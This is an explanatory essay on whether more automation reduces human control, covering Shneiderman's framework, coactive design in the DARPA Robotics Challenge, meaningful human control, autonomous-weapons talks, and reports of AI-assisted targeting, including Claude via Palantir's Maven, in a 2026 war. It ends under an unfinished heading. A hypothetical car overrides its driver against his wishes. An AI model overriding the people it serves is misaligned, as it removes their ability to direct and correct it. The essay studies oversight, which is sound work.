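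He also divides control by time. NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, but controllers on Earth decide where they explore. On an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots control the plane from minute to minute, and managers decide on maintenance from week to week. He uses "shared control" in an unusual sense, for cases where the person and the computer handle different features, as when a photographer composes the picture while the camera focuses.

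### No measure for either axis

Shneiderman concedes that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, people place the same tool at different points on the two scales. He cites spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that calls his framework revolutionary, gives a word processor with a spell-checker as an example of low automation and low control.

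Shneiderman's horizontal axis seems to combine how much a machine does alone with how sophisticated it is, which makes even a mousetrap hard to place. He rates it low on automation, presumably because it is simple. But once set, it does the whole job without further human input, which would put it near the top of the ten-level scale. The drip bag is hard to place for the same reason.

Later writers have also changed the meaning of the quadrants. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) calls high automation with low control "over-automation" and the reverse "over-control". Shneiderman places airbags in the first of those quadrants and pianos in the second, and treats only the outer edges as dangerous. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI act alone on low-risk tasks but only support human decisions on high-risk ones. That rule would be hard to apply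 to a defibrillator, which is high-risk and has to act at once.

The lack of a measure makes it hard to test the claim that systems high on both axes are safer. Shneiderman places the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation with inadequate human control, and the trustworthy cars he hopes for by 2040 at high on both. If people decide that a system lacked control only after it has crashed, the framework can never be shown to be wrong. A fair test would score systems first and look at their safety records afterwards. Shneiderman expected others to challenge his ideas and test them with quantitative research.

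Control could be measured by comparing response time with warning time, as Rødseth and Wennersberg do for ships. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls Shneiderman's framework "programmatic" and describes the processes that could make high automation and high control compatible.

Two recent experiments measured how much control people feel they have. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One version asked the user to confirm each record. Another saved the record at once but let the user undo it. The fully automatic version started the recognition itself, saved the record and offered no routine undo. Participants handled placebos or empty containers, and 27 of them gave complete ratings.

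On a five-point scale for autonomy and control, the version with confirmation scored 3.86, the one with undo 4.01 and the fully automatic one 3.14. Users could give up the confirmation step without feeling less in control, as long as they could undo the result. This supports Shneiderman's principle of reversible actions. But in the fully automatic version, users neither started the process nor had an undo button, so the study doesn't show whether full automation with an undo button would have scored as well. Evidence on that combination would matter most for Shneiderman's argument.

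*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025) compared two AI assistants for complicated software. One did the whole task, while the other guided users step by step and let them automate the steps they chose. Of 20 participants, 18 felt more in control with the guided assistant when using a spreadsheet, and 16 felt so when using a design program. Eleven described full automation as a gamble. Participants generally felt less in control with more automation, as the single scale would predict. Neither experiment shows how well people could correct a serious error, because someone can feel in control of a system they couldn't stop in time.

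### Whose control, and over what

Most of Shneiderman's convincing examples are everyday devices: cameras, thermostats, ovens and elevators. Their mistakes usually do little harm, or engineers have had decades to make them safe. Yet he says the combination of high automation and high control is most needed for complex, poorly understood tasks, which he places at the research frontier. He gives only one sentence to surgical robots that help surgeons make more precise incisions. His examples show that high automation and high control can go together in a familiar product, but they are weaker evidence about an unfamiliar and dangerous one.

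In many examples that combine high automation with high human control, the person and the machine control different things. A resident chooses a temperature, and the thermostat switches the heating on and off. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) applies the framework to schools in a similar way, advising teachers to use AI extensively but keep control over consequential decisions. This advice is sensible, but it works by leaving those decisions to the teacher, so the whole job can score high on both scales even if no single decision does.

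Automation can also shift control from one person to another. Shneiderman expects that drivers will eventually need less control of their cars, while regional centres modelled on air traffic control manage thousands of vehicles and adjust road speeds. Whether human control has increased would then depend on whom the designer counts, since control room staff would gain power over the traffic while drivers lost some.

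Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023), in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, make a more basic objection. They read the framework as relying on supervisory control, and they point out that people are bad at monitoring machines. People get bored and distracted, and their skills fade. Shneiderman had already listed vigilance and the loss of skill as unsolved problems in 2020. In 2022 he suggested that software could help by alerting people and giving them feedback on their performance, but he gave no evidence that this works. The objection is serious for control centres and self-driving cars, but it hardly applies to a camera, whose user is busy taking the picture.

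HFES's *Book Review* (2022), from the professional society for human factors specialists, is much more favorable. It recommends the book and finds its message close to what the field has taught for 40 years. But the reviewer wanted more references to recent human factors research, where a reader would look for evidence on vigilance.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also say that Shneiderman preserves control by limiting automation, and that people sometimes want to hand a job over entirely. They quote the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who has debated Shneiderman in public, as saying that even with a perfect interface for fixing a car engine, she would want someone else to fix it. Shneiderman's framework has some room for this, since a dishwasher's owner picks a setting and walks away. But it tends to treat control as a benefit, when for some people it is a chore. Several of the older adults whom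 You and Zhou interviewed had poor memory, weak eyesight or shaking hands, and preferred the fully automatic medication system because each confirmation was extra work for them.

Shneiderman has since applied his interface principles to chatbots. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a mailing-list message of March 2026, he proposed adding a control panel to ChatGPT so that users could see and select goals, tones and formats (Shneiderman, 2026). He said the chatbot had 25 built-in styles that most users didn't know about. He believes such a panel would lead people to attempt more ambitious tasks, but he reported no test of it. The panel would help users control how an answer is written more than it would help them judge whether the answer is true.

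The message also quotes a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shah accepts that AI is a tool but worries that calling it "just a tool" understates the practical stakes, because a hammer does not change what its users believe they know. He suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

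## The case for designing how people and machines depend on each other

Designers using Shneiderman's square still have to decide how much automation and how much human control a design should have. Researchers associated with the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) prefer to start with interdependence, or what the person and the machine need from each other. They include Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich. David Woods of Ohio State University has written with them.

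Critics mainly object that levels of automation treat a task as something that can pass from person to machine while everything else stays the same. A household robot may clean a kitchen by itself, but its owner now has to set its goals, check its progress and rescue it when it gets stuck, which is a different job from cleaning and takes different skills. Critics call the belief that a machine can simply take a person's place the substitution myth.

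Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, attack this belief and six related ones. They wrote in 2013, soon after the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. In paraphrase, the myths are:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound basis for planning development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
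4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The sixth is the substitution myth. Bradshaw and colleagues add that automation often fails to reduce anyone's workload, because organisations use each improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that keeping people out can make sense for some factory jobs. Their article is an essay with no new measurements. Its table comparing the promised benefits of automation with experience comes from a 1997 handbook chapter that Woods co-wrote.

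### Two meanings of autonomy

Bradshaw and colleagues split autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The usual idea of machine autonomy, acting without a person's help or approval, does not separate the two.

Problems arise when a machine's self-sufficiency and self-direction don't match. A car that can hold its lane but can't cope with roadworks has limited self-sufficiency. If the driver stops watching, the car becomes self-directed by default, and nobody is ready to take over when it reaches the roadworks. Bradshaw and colleagues call this error over-trust.

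They call the opposite error under-reliance, and their example is NASA's early Mars rovers. A large team of engineers directed the rovers closely and left some of their abilities unused, because a failure would have cost so much. NASA's caution may have been sensible rather than an error, since nobody could free a stuck rover.

A machine can be capable and free to act but hard to work with because people can't tell what it is doing or when it will finish. Woods calls this "strong silent automation".

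Distinguishing self-directedness from self-sufficiency narrows the supposed trade-off between autonomy and control, because only greater self-directedness means less outside control by definition. A more self-sufficient rover might be able to cross a boulder field unaided, but its controllers can still decide whether to send it across.

### What the short list of levels left out

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table from 1978. Beside the description of each level, the table had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows showing how one step led to the next. The steps included asking for options, finding them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and reporting the result. The short list of 2000 dropped both columns, so every line describes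 what the computer does.

The original title also limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision, but later researchers applied them to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The cars in a 2007 race through mock city streets had to find their own way round a course, but none of them could have done a broader task such as going out to buy groceries.

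As an example of a fuller table, they redrew a slightly altered level 6 with two more columns, one for what the human needs from the computer and one for what the computer needs from the human. They then asked what would happen if the computer selected an action without waiting for a request. This would count as more autonomy on the scale, but their table shows that the person can also no longer start the selection or see the options. A designer who knows this could restore one without the other, perhaps by displaying the options while the computer chooses.

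The redrawing also exposed an omission in the original that is serious for anyone interested in human control. At level 6 the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the table contains no step for stopping it.

### Observability, predictability and directability

The group calls its design method coactive design. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines dependence as lacking something a task requires, such as a skill, knowledge or enough battery power. Interdependence is the set of relationships people and machines use to manage such gaps when they work together.

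Meeting one need can create another. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around obstacles, but once they work together, the dog relies on the person to choose the destination. The same thing happens when an engineer automates part of a job.

Some dependencies are hard: the job can't proceed unless someone meets them. Others are soft: help is optional but useful, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies. A scale that measures only whether the machine can manage alone doesn't account for this kind of help.

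To support these relationships, a design needs three properties:

- **Observability:** each party can see what matters about the other's state, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party acts predictably enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

All three properties apply in both directions between people and machines, so a robot that warns its operator of a hazard is directing the operator. The aim is to have just enough of each property to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

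### A robot walks up to a hose

The group tested the method in the Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the first phase, held in simulation in 2013, each team remotely operated a virtual copy of the same humanoid robot, Atlas, over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to walk to a hose, pick it up, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

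An interdependence analysis first divides such a job into small parts and lists what each part requires. To plan its footsteps, for example, the robot has to know where the hose is. The designer then judges how well the robot could do each part and how much the operator could help, and does the same with the roles reversed. The designer records each judgement as a colour. For the one doing the work, green means able, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means partly able and red means unable. For the helper, green means help would improve efficiency, yellow means it would improve reliability, orange means it is essential and red means no useful help is possible.

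The IHMC robot couldn't recognise a hose, but the operator could easily spot one on video. Because of this hard dependency, the operator needed to see the robot's camera feed and have a way to give the robot the hose's position.

The team's solution was a virtual hose that the operator dragged into place on a 3D model of the scene. The planning software used it to work out where the robot should stand and to generate the footsteps. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back.

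While the robot was taking the steps, however, the half-second delay meant the operator could do little to help it balance, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable.

The table below lists the main parts of the job. The last column gives the nearest rank on the ten-level scale. Johnson and colleagues did not assign these ranks.

| Part of the job | What the robot can do | What the operator can do | What the design needs | Nearest level |
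| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the hose | Nothing | Recognise it on video | A way to mark it for the robot | 1 |
| Plan the footsteps | Plan them once it has the hose's position | Supply and correct the position | A marker that person and software can both use | 5 or above, depending on who approves the plan |
| Take the steps | Walk and balance | Very little | Reliable walking software | 7 or above |
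| Position the hand | Do it, but not reliably | Do it, but not reliably | Support for both, and ways for each to help the other | No single level |
| Check the grip | Nothing | See whether the hand holds the hose | A view from beyond the hand | 1 |

Finding the hose and checking the grip both rank at level 1, but they need quite different tools, and a designer wouldn't know to build either from the ranks alone. Here, deciding who does what was hard to separate from designing the screens, because the operator could check the grip only with a view that the hand didn't block. This weakens a possible defense of levels, that they were only meant to settle who does what and that designing the screens comes afterwards.

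### How the method fared in competition

The team learned most from a failed attempt to automate grasping and lifting the hose. It recorded a successful run as a script and played it back, but the robot couldn't check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so, which led to "many frustrating failures". The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a preview of each action, but any error still meant abandoning the script and making a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

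Over five runs of the hose task, the team used about 50 scripts, and half ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused scripts nine times and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from every failure. The robot could still play a whole script by itself, so the operator gained control without any loss of automation.

Having several ways to do the same thing also helped. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real one couldn't reach the chosen position. The other 1% controlled individual joints. Johnson and colleagues say they would have failed three of the five runs without that option.

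IHMC won the virtual phase with 52 of 60 points, against 39 for the second-place team. Twenty-six teams had qualified. Every team had the same simulated robot, so hardware can't explain the gap, but better walking software or a more skilled operator might. No team attempted the tasks both with and without coactive design. The script episode is more persuasive than the score because the same team changed one part of its design and could see what happened.

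The later phases used real robots. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017), in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, report that the team finished first or second in all three phases, but they concede that the schedule left little room for experiments. The team came second in the 2015 finals. The Robot Report described IHMC's approach as a "sliding scale of autonomy" that let the operator take over when the robot was stuck, and said the third-placed team worked similarly.

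A rival team's account makes IHMC's method look less distinctive. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found that the leading Atlas teams divided the work between operators and robots in much the same way. Operators pointed out targets and could correct mistakes, while robots planned and carried out the walking. If most good teams arrived at this arrangement, it probably works, but a team may not need interdependence tables to find it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented their tools without the method.

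Atkeson and colleagues also report that each of the top six teams had at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. A software bug that IHMC's testing had missed helped cause its robot to fall on the stairs. The researchers concluded that improving how people and robots work together was the cheapest way to improve performance. This conclusion fits the group's priorities, but the operator errors show that human involvement caused failures as well as preventing them.

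The best independent evidence comes from *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), a study of 20 of the 23 finalists that included watching their operators at work. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when they combined data from several sensors. These findings are correlations among teams that differed in many other ways, and they support the idea behind coactive design more than the method itself.

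### Teammates or tools

The IHMC group wants machines to act as "team players", but Shneiderman thinks the metaphor is a mistake. He argues that computers are not people, and that designers who imitate human teamwork may neglect what computers do best, such as searching vast databases or using sensors people lack. People may also hold the machine responsible for decisions that belong to its makers and users. He would rather call such machines powerful tools or remotely operated devices.

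Bradshaw and colleagues answer part of this in their own writings. They say that only people bear responsibility for the consequences and decide how much authority to delegate. They also describe humans and machines as fundamentally different, and expect even the best machines to remain limited in generality "for the foreseeable future". Today's general-purpose AI models have weakened that forecast, but the point about responsibility holds however capable the machine is.

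Shneiderman's worry applies more strongly to some of the group's other language. Johnson and colleagues write that participants in joint activity share "an obligation to coordinate". A person can owe this to a colleague, but a robot can only run software that sends a warning when its makers intended, and people are at fault if the warning never arrives.

In practice the two sides would probably build similar machines. IHMC's virtual hose and colour-coded arm are visible controls with quick feedback and easy correction, which is roughly what Shneiderman asks of a good interface. They would disagree more over a machine that interrupts or redirects its user, since the IHMC group wants people and machines to influence each other.

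### Machines that are hard to predict

Coactive design requires designers to know a lot about the machine. Johnson and colleagues build on a 2001 thesis by the roboticist Terry Fong, whose robot could ask its operator "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. Fong could add these questions because the robot had separate stages for perceiving an obstacle and deciding how to respond. Johnson and colleagues stress that treating the robot as a black box would have made this impossible. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate stage at which a person could help.

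The scripts suggest a partial way round this. An operator who can preview, pause and change a machine's next action doesn't need to know how the software chose it. This works if they can recognise a bad action in time to stop it. The operator could see whether a hand was holding a hose, but many errors are harder to spot.

Reliability is a harder problem, because the colours depend on the designer's estimate of what the machine can do. Yellow covers every machine that is less than fully reliable, so one that fails once in a thousand attempts gets the same colour as one that fails one time in three. The estimate may also be wrong outside the laboratory. Atkeson and colleagues report that a drill bit slightly longer than the one used in practice caused problems for KAIST, the South Korean team that won the finals. If such a small change can disrupt a robot programmed for a known task, a designer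 will struggle to fill in the table for software that learns its behaviour and faces tasks nobody listed.

The number of automated systems matters too. In *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) observe that operators often work with several systems that communicate poorly with one another. In air traffic control, a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft adds a window to the screen, and the older displays remain. Each display may make one system easier to observe, but a controller in a hurry has to choose which to look at.

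Lundberg and Johansson think research on dividing tasks between people and machines has more in common with research on teamwork than supporters of either suggest. Their notation records when the person or the machine perceives, decides and acts, and whether each exchange concerns a broad goal or a small detail. It can show that a controller received a warning too late to use it, which a table of abilities might not show. But it describes particular episodes, so someone still has to foresee which ones matter.

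## The case for judging control by reasons and responsibility

The IHMC group's tables list what a robot and its operator need from each other during a job. They leave out people involved earlier, such as the engineer who wrote the software and the official who approved the machine for use. Some philosophers think these people can control a machine, and that an operator with a finger on the button may not. They call their standard for control "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and say it still has no universally accepted definition.

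Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that much later work builds on. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its conduct must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). Neither condition requires a steering wheel, a veto or an approval button.

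### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who can't go outside to help a stranger is not to blame, because the phobia would keep them indoors even when they saw a strong reason to go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the same test to the person and machine together.

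For tracking, they borrow an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander relies on software to detect whether children are at a target. Two things must then be true:

- If children were there, the software would report them.
- If no children were there, the software would not report any.

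The system must also act on the answer as the commander's reasons require, for instance by calling off the attack.

A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

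A drunk driver is a simple example of tracing. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. With a complex machine, responsibility may be traced to a designer, a manager or a commander. That person must be able to understand the machine's capabilities and possible effects, and to recognize that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

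The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack proper training. None of them meets the condition, even though they all mean well. If the weapon kills civilians, there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly take the blame. Tracing is mainly meant to prevent such an accident by ensuring that someone is able and motivated to act beforehand.

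### Why a person in the loop is not enough

An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may know nothing about what the button will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that taking part in a decision does not give a person meaningful control over it.

They also argue that a person can have such control without taking part at the last moment. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, had argued that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, which would confine the weapon to situations where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the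 laws of war in that place, its resistance to hacking and whether staff could switch it off in time, and may not be able to do so even if the rules require it.

The theory therefore allows a highly autonomous weapon to be under meaningful human control, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the robots of 2018 would fail the test on a battlefield. They also accept the uncomfortable result that a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is under meaningful human control when a commander who knows this uses it to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon meets both conditions because it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame, but meeting them doesn't make its conduct good.

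Machine autonomy and human control are not zero-sum under this definition, but that follows from how control is defined, just as the trade-off does on the ten-level scale. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid the trade-off by leaving the operator's actions out of their definition. An operator may still lose human control in the broad sense, which is the power to stop or correct the machine.

### Three cars

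Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the theory to cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. They order reasons by how closely each one bears on what the car does. An intention to brake is proximal, or close to the action. A plan to get home safely is more distal, and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still. A time delay does not change this order. If someone on Earth decides to steer a Mars rover around a crater, that intention is proximal even if the rover turns 14 minutes later.

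An ordinary hand-driven car tracks the driver's proximal intentions very well, since it turns when the driver turns the wheel. It has no information about the driver's plans, but the driver translates those plans into movements. Tracing responsibility is usually simple too, because drivers have passed a test and know that a crash may be their fault. If someone has tampered with the brakes, responsibility traces to that person instead.

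The supervised car does worse. In 2016, two years before Walter Huang's death, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. The car still tracked his proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it failed to track his plan to arrive alive, because its sensors did not recognise the lorry and it could not detect that he was in no position to step in. A car that could detect this might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane.

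Tracing was also weak. Tesla argued that the driver had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that he may have had too little training or experience to know the car's limits or his own, and that the name "autopilot" may have misled him. A manufacturer may understand such limits well but pass responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. Knowledge and responsibility then belong to different people, as with the programmers and commanders.

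Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control, because a car needs better software to respond to a driver's plans as reliably as it responds to the pedals. This is convincing for tracking, but tracing could get harder, since drivers may find it more difficult to learn a car's limits when those limits rarely show.

A passenger in a driverless car, like one on a train, chooses little beyond the destination. Most of the reasons the car tracks are those of lawmakers and designers. A white paper from the research organisation SINTEF gives the example of a software update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and more distance from other traffic. Road design can also help maintain control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to cope with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate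 lane.

Tracing responsibility for a driverless car has to lead to someone at the manufacturer, the operating company or the regulator, rather than to the passenger. That person needs to understand what the car can do and its likely effects, but not every step of its software. A large company could still fail this test if its engineers understand the car's limits but its managers take the responsibility, because no one person would do both. Whether the car crashes less often than a human driver has to be judged from safety records, not from whether it passes both tests.

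Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch how a car might handle conflicting reasons, using two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Two invented drivers who come across the same wreck at night illustrate the rules. Lucy is steering by hand in thick fog and doesn't see it. Her car swerves around it because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John sees the wreck but wants to drive on. His car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

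Lucy would probably be grateful for what her car did. John can no longer make his car do what he wants, yet by this standard the car is under human control because it follows society's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could give drivers more freedom and that they are not advocating cars like John's. The example still shows how far their sense of control can be from the ordinary one. It also raises the problem Shneiderman encountered with speed caps, since John might have had an injured child in the back.

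### Approving targets at speed

Military targeting is a harder test, because a person may approve every strike and still have little chance to catch a mistake. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of under 90 seconds per target. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

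The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because the number of reviewers is unknown. A single reviewer would have had less than a minute and a half for each one. Fifty people working at the same time without a break could have spent up to 72 minutes on each. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war began. The speed is a reason to ask what the reviewers could check, but it doesn't prove that they approved targets without checking them.

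One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

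If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the targeting process failed to track the facts that mattered, because old data would have led to the same target whether or not children were there. Even if Palantir is right about its software, and every other piece of software also worked as intended, the process as a whole could still have been outside meaningful human control. If someone ignored a warning, the failure was at least partly human, and better software might not have prevented it.

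The tracing condition depends on what the person who approved the strike was in a position to know. A reviewer might meet it if they could see how old the intelligence was, had time to question it and knew how often the system was wrong, but not if they saw only a recommendation and a button, though someone higher up might still meet it. Amodei's uncertainty suggests that the maker of the model could not have met it for this strike, and the public evidence doesn't show whether anyone did.

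### Control, judgment and autonomy in Geneva

The United States has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a 2012 US directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials considered "control" too restrictive because it might imply that a weapon needs constant human input. American diplomats also pointed out that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they approved its recommended strikes by reflex.

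Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say something very similar about the person in the loop. But judgment without control also has a weakness, because a commander might think carefully before launching a weapon and then be unable to call it back when a school bus arrives.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons.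 CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents whose resistance weakened the agreement.

The experts' most recent report, which they adopted in September, uses all three ideas. It defines the weapons by their autonomy, as systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that defining the weapons by what they can do makes the definition much broader. Read literally, it could cover a weapon whose operator approves every shot, if the weapon could also fire without approval.

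The rules on use in the December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a later draft kept the requirement for both and added that the weapons must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Part of the drafting resembles tracing. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a campaign group's statement to the experts in March, welcomed wording that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, as well as measures to help users understand how the weapons work.

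States still disagree about what these words require. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye states that the final report's references to control and human judgment do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report does not reflect all the progress made in the talks, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC still asks for "meaningful human control". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held alongside the September session whose title includes the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

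### Can anyone measure it?

Tracking is hard to measure because it concerns what a system would do in situations that may never arise, and nobody can test them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reliability threshold and that it should vary with the use. A care robot, for example, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

Partial tests are possible, though. Showing the classifier a husky in the snow would have exposed its error. An armed force could similarly insert a school into old target files and check whether the software and the reviewers notice. For tracing, it could ask commanders to predict when a weapon will fail and compare their answers with trial results, then ask them to name who would answer for a mistake. Research on cars is moving in this direction, for example in Suryana's Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising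 Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

A test can't determine whose reasons should count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer their scale as a way to sort reasons, and leave that choice to public debate. They describe reasons largely as intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp (2022) sees a more basic problem, and argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really do count for or against an action. On that view, the weapon in the unlawful attack would presumably fail the test, since it doesn't respond to the strongest reasons against firing.

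Veluwenkamp also finds that using tracking to identify who is responsible conflicts with moral theories on which everyone has the same reasons, such as many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. If the commander, the programmer and the civilian all have the same reason to prevent a death, knowing which reasons a weapon tracks can't help to identify who is responsible for the death. Supporters of meaningful human control would have to stop using tracking this way or reject those theories. Engineers can probably accept this, because tracing could still identify the responsible person.

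The objection about distant designers matters more in practice. A company could name an engineer who understood its car and accepted responsibility for it, and then claim that the car is under human control even though nobody can stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this, because tracing requires someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm. But the engineer may have met that requirement before the car was sold and still be unable to prevent a crash that is ten seconds away.

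Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, suggest a way to give designers credit without overstating it. They divide oversight into three layers. In the first, someone can halt or correct a single output in real time. In the second, developers watch the whole system for patterns and retrain or redesign it. The third is the enforcement of rules and contracts. The distant engineer works in the second layer and can prevent future crashes, but someone else would have to stop a crash as it unfolds.

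They also warn of the opposite mistake, where an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They call the result an illusion of human control. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, so a reviewer who approves every strike and never catches an error would score badly.

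## Whether more automation must mean less human control

A reviewer who can veto every strike but never catches an error has plenty of authority and very little control. Much of the dispute over levels of automation comes from treating authority and control as the same thing. Someone who says that automation reduces human control could be making any of three claims:

- When a person and a machine disagree about a decision, only one of them can prevail.
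- The more a machine does, the less often things turn out as the person wants.
- The more a machine does, the less able the person is to step in when it goes wrong.

For a single decision, more automation means less human control by definition. Shneiderman notes that airline pilots can engage reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. If a pilot tries to engage it in the air, the interlock blocks it, and any authority that designers give the interlock is taken from the pilot.

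The claim about outcomes doesn't follow from this. A pilot who can't reverse the engines in mid-air is, if anything, more likely to land safely, which is what the pilot wants. The claim about stepping in is a prediction about how people behave. It could be true of most systems without being logically necessary.

### One hour, 100 decisions

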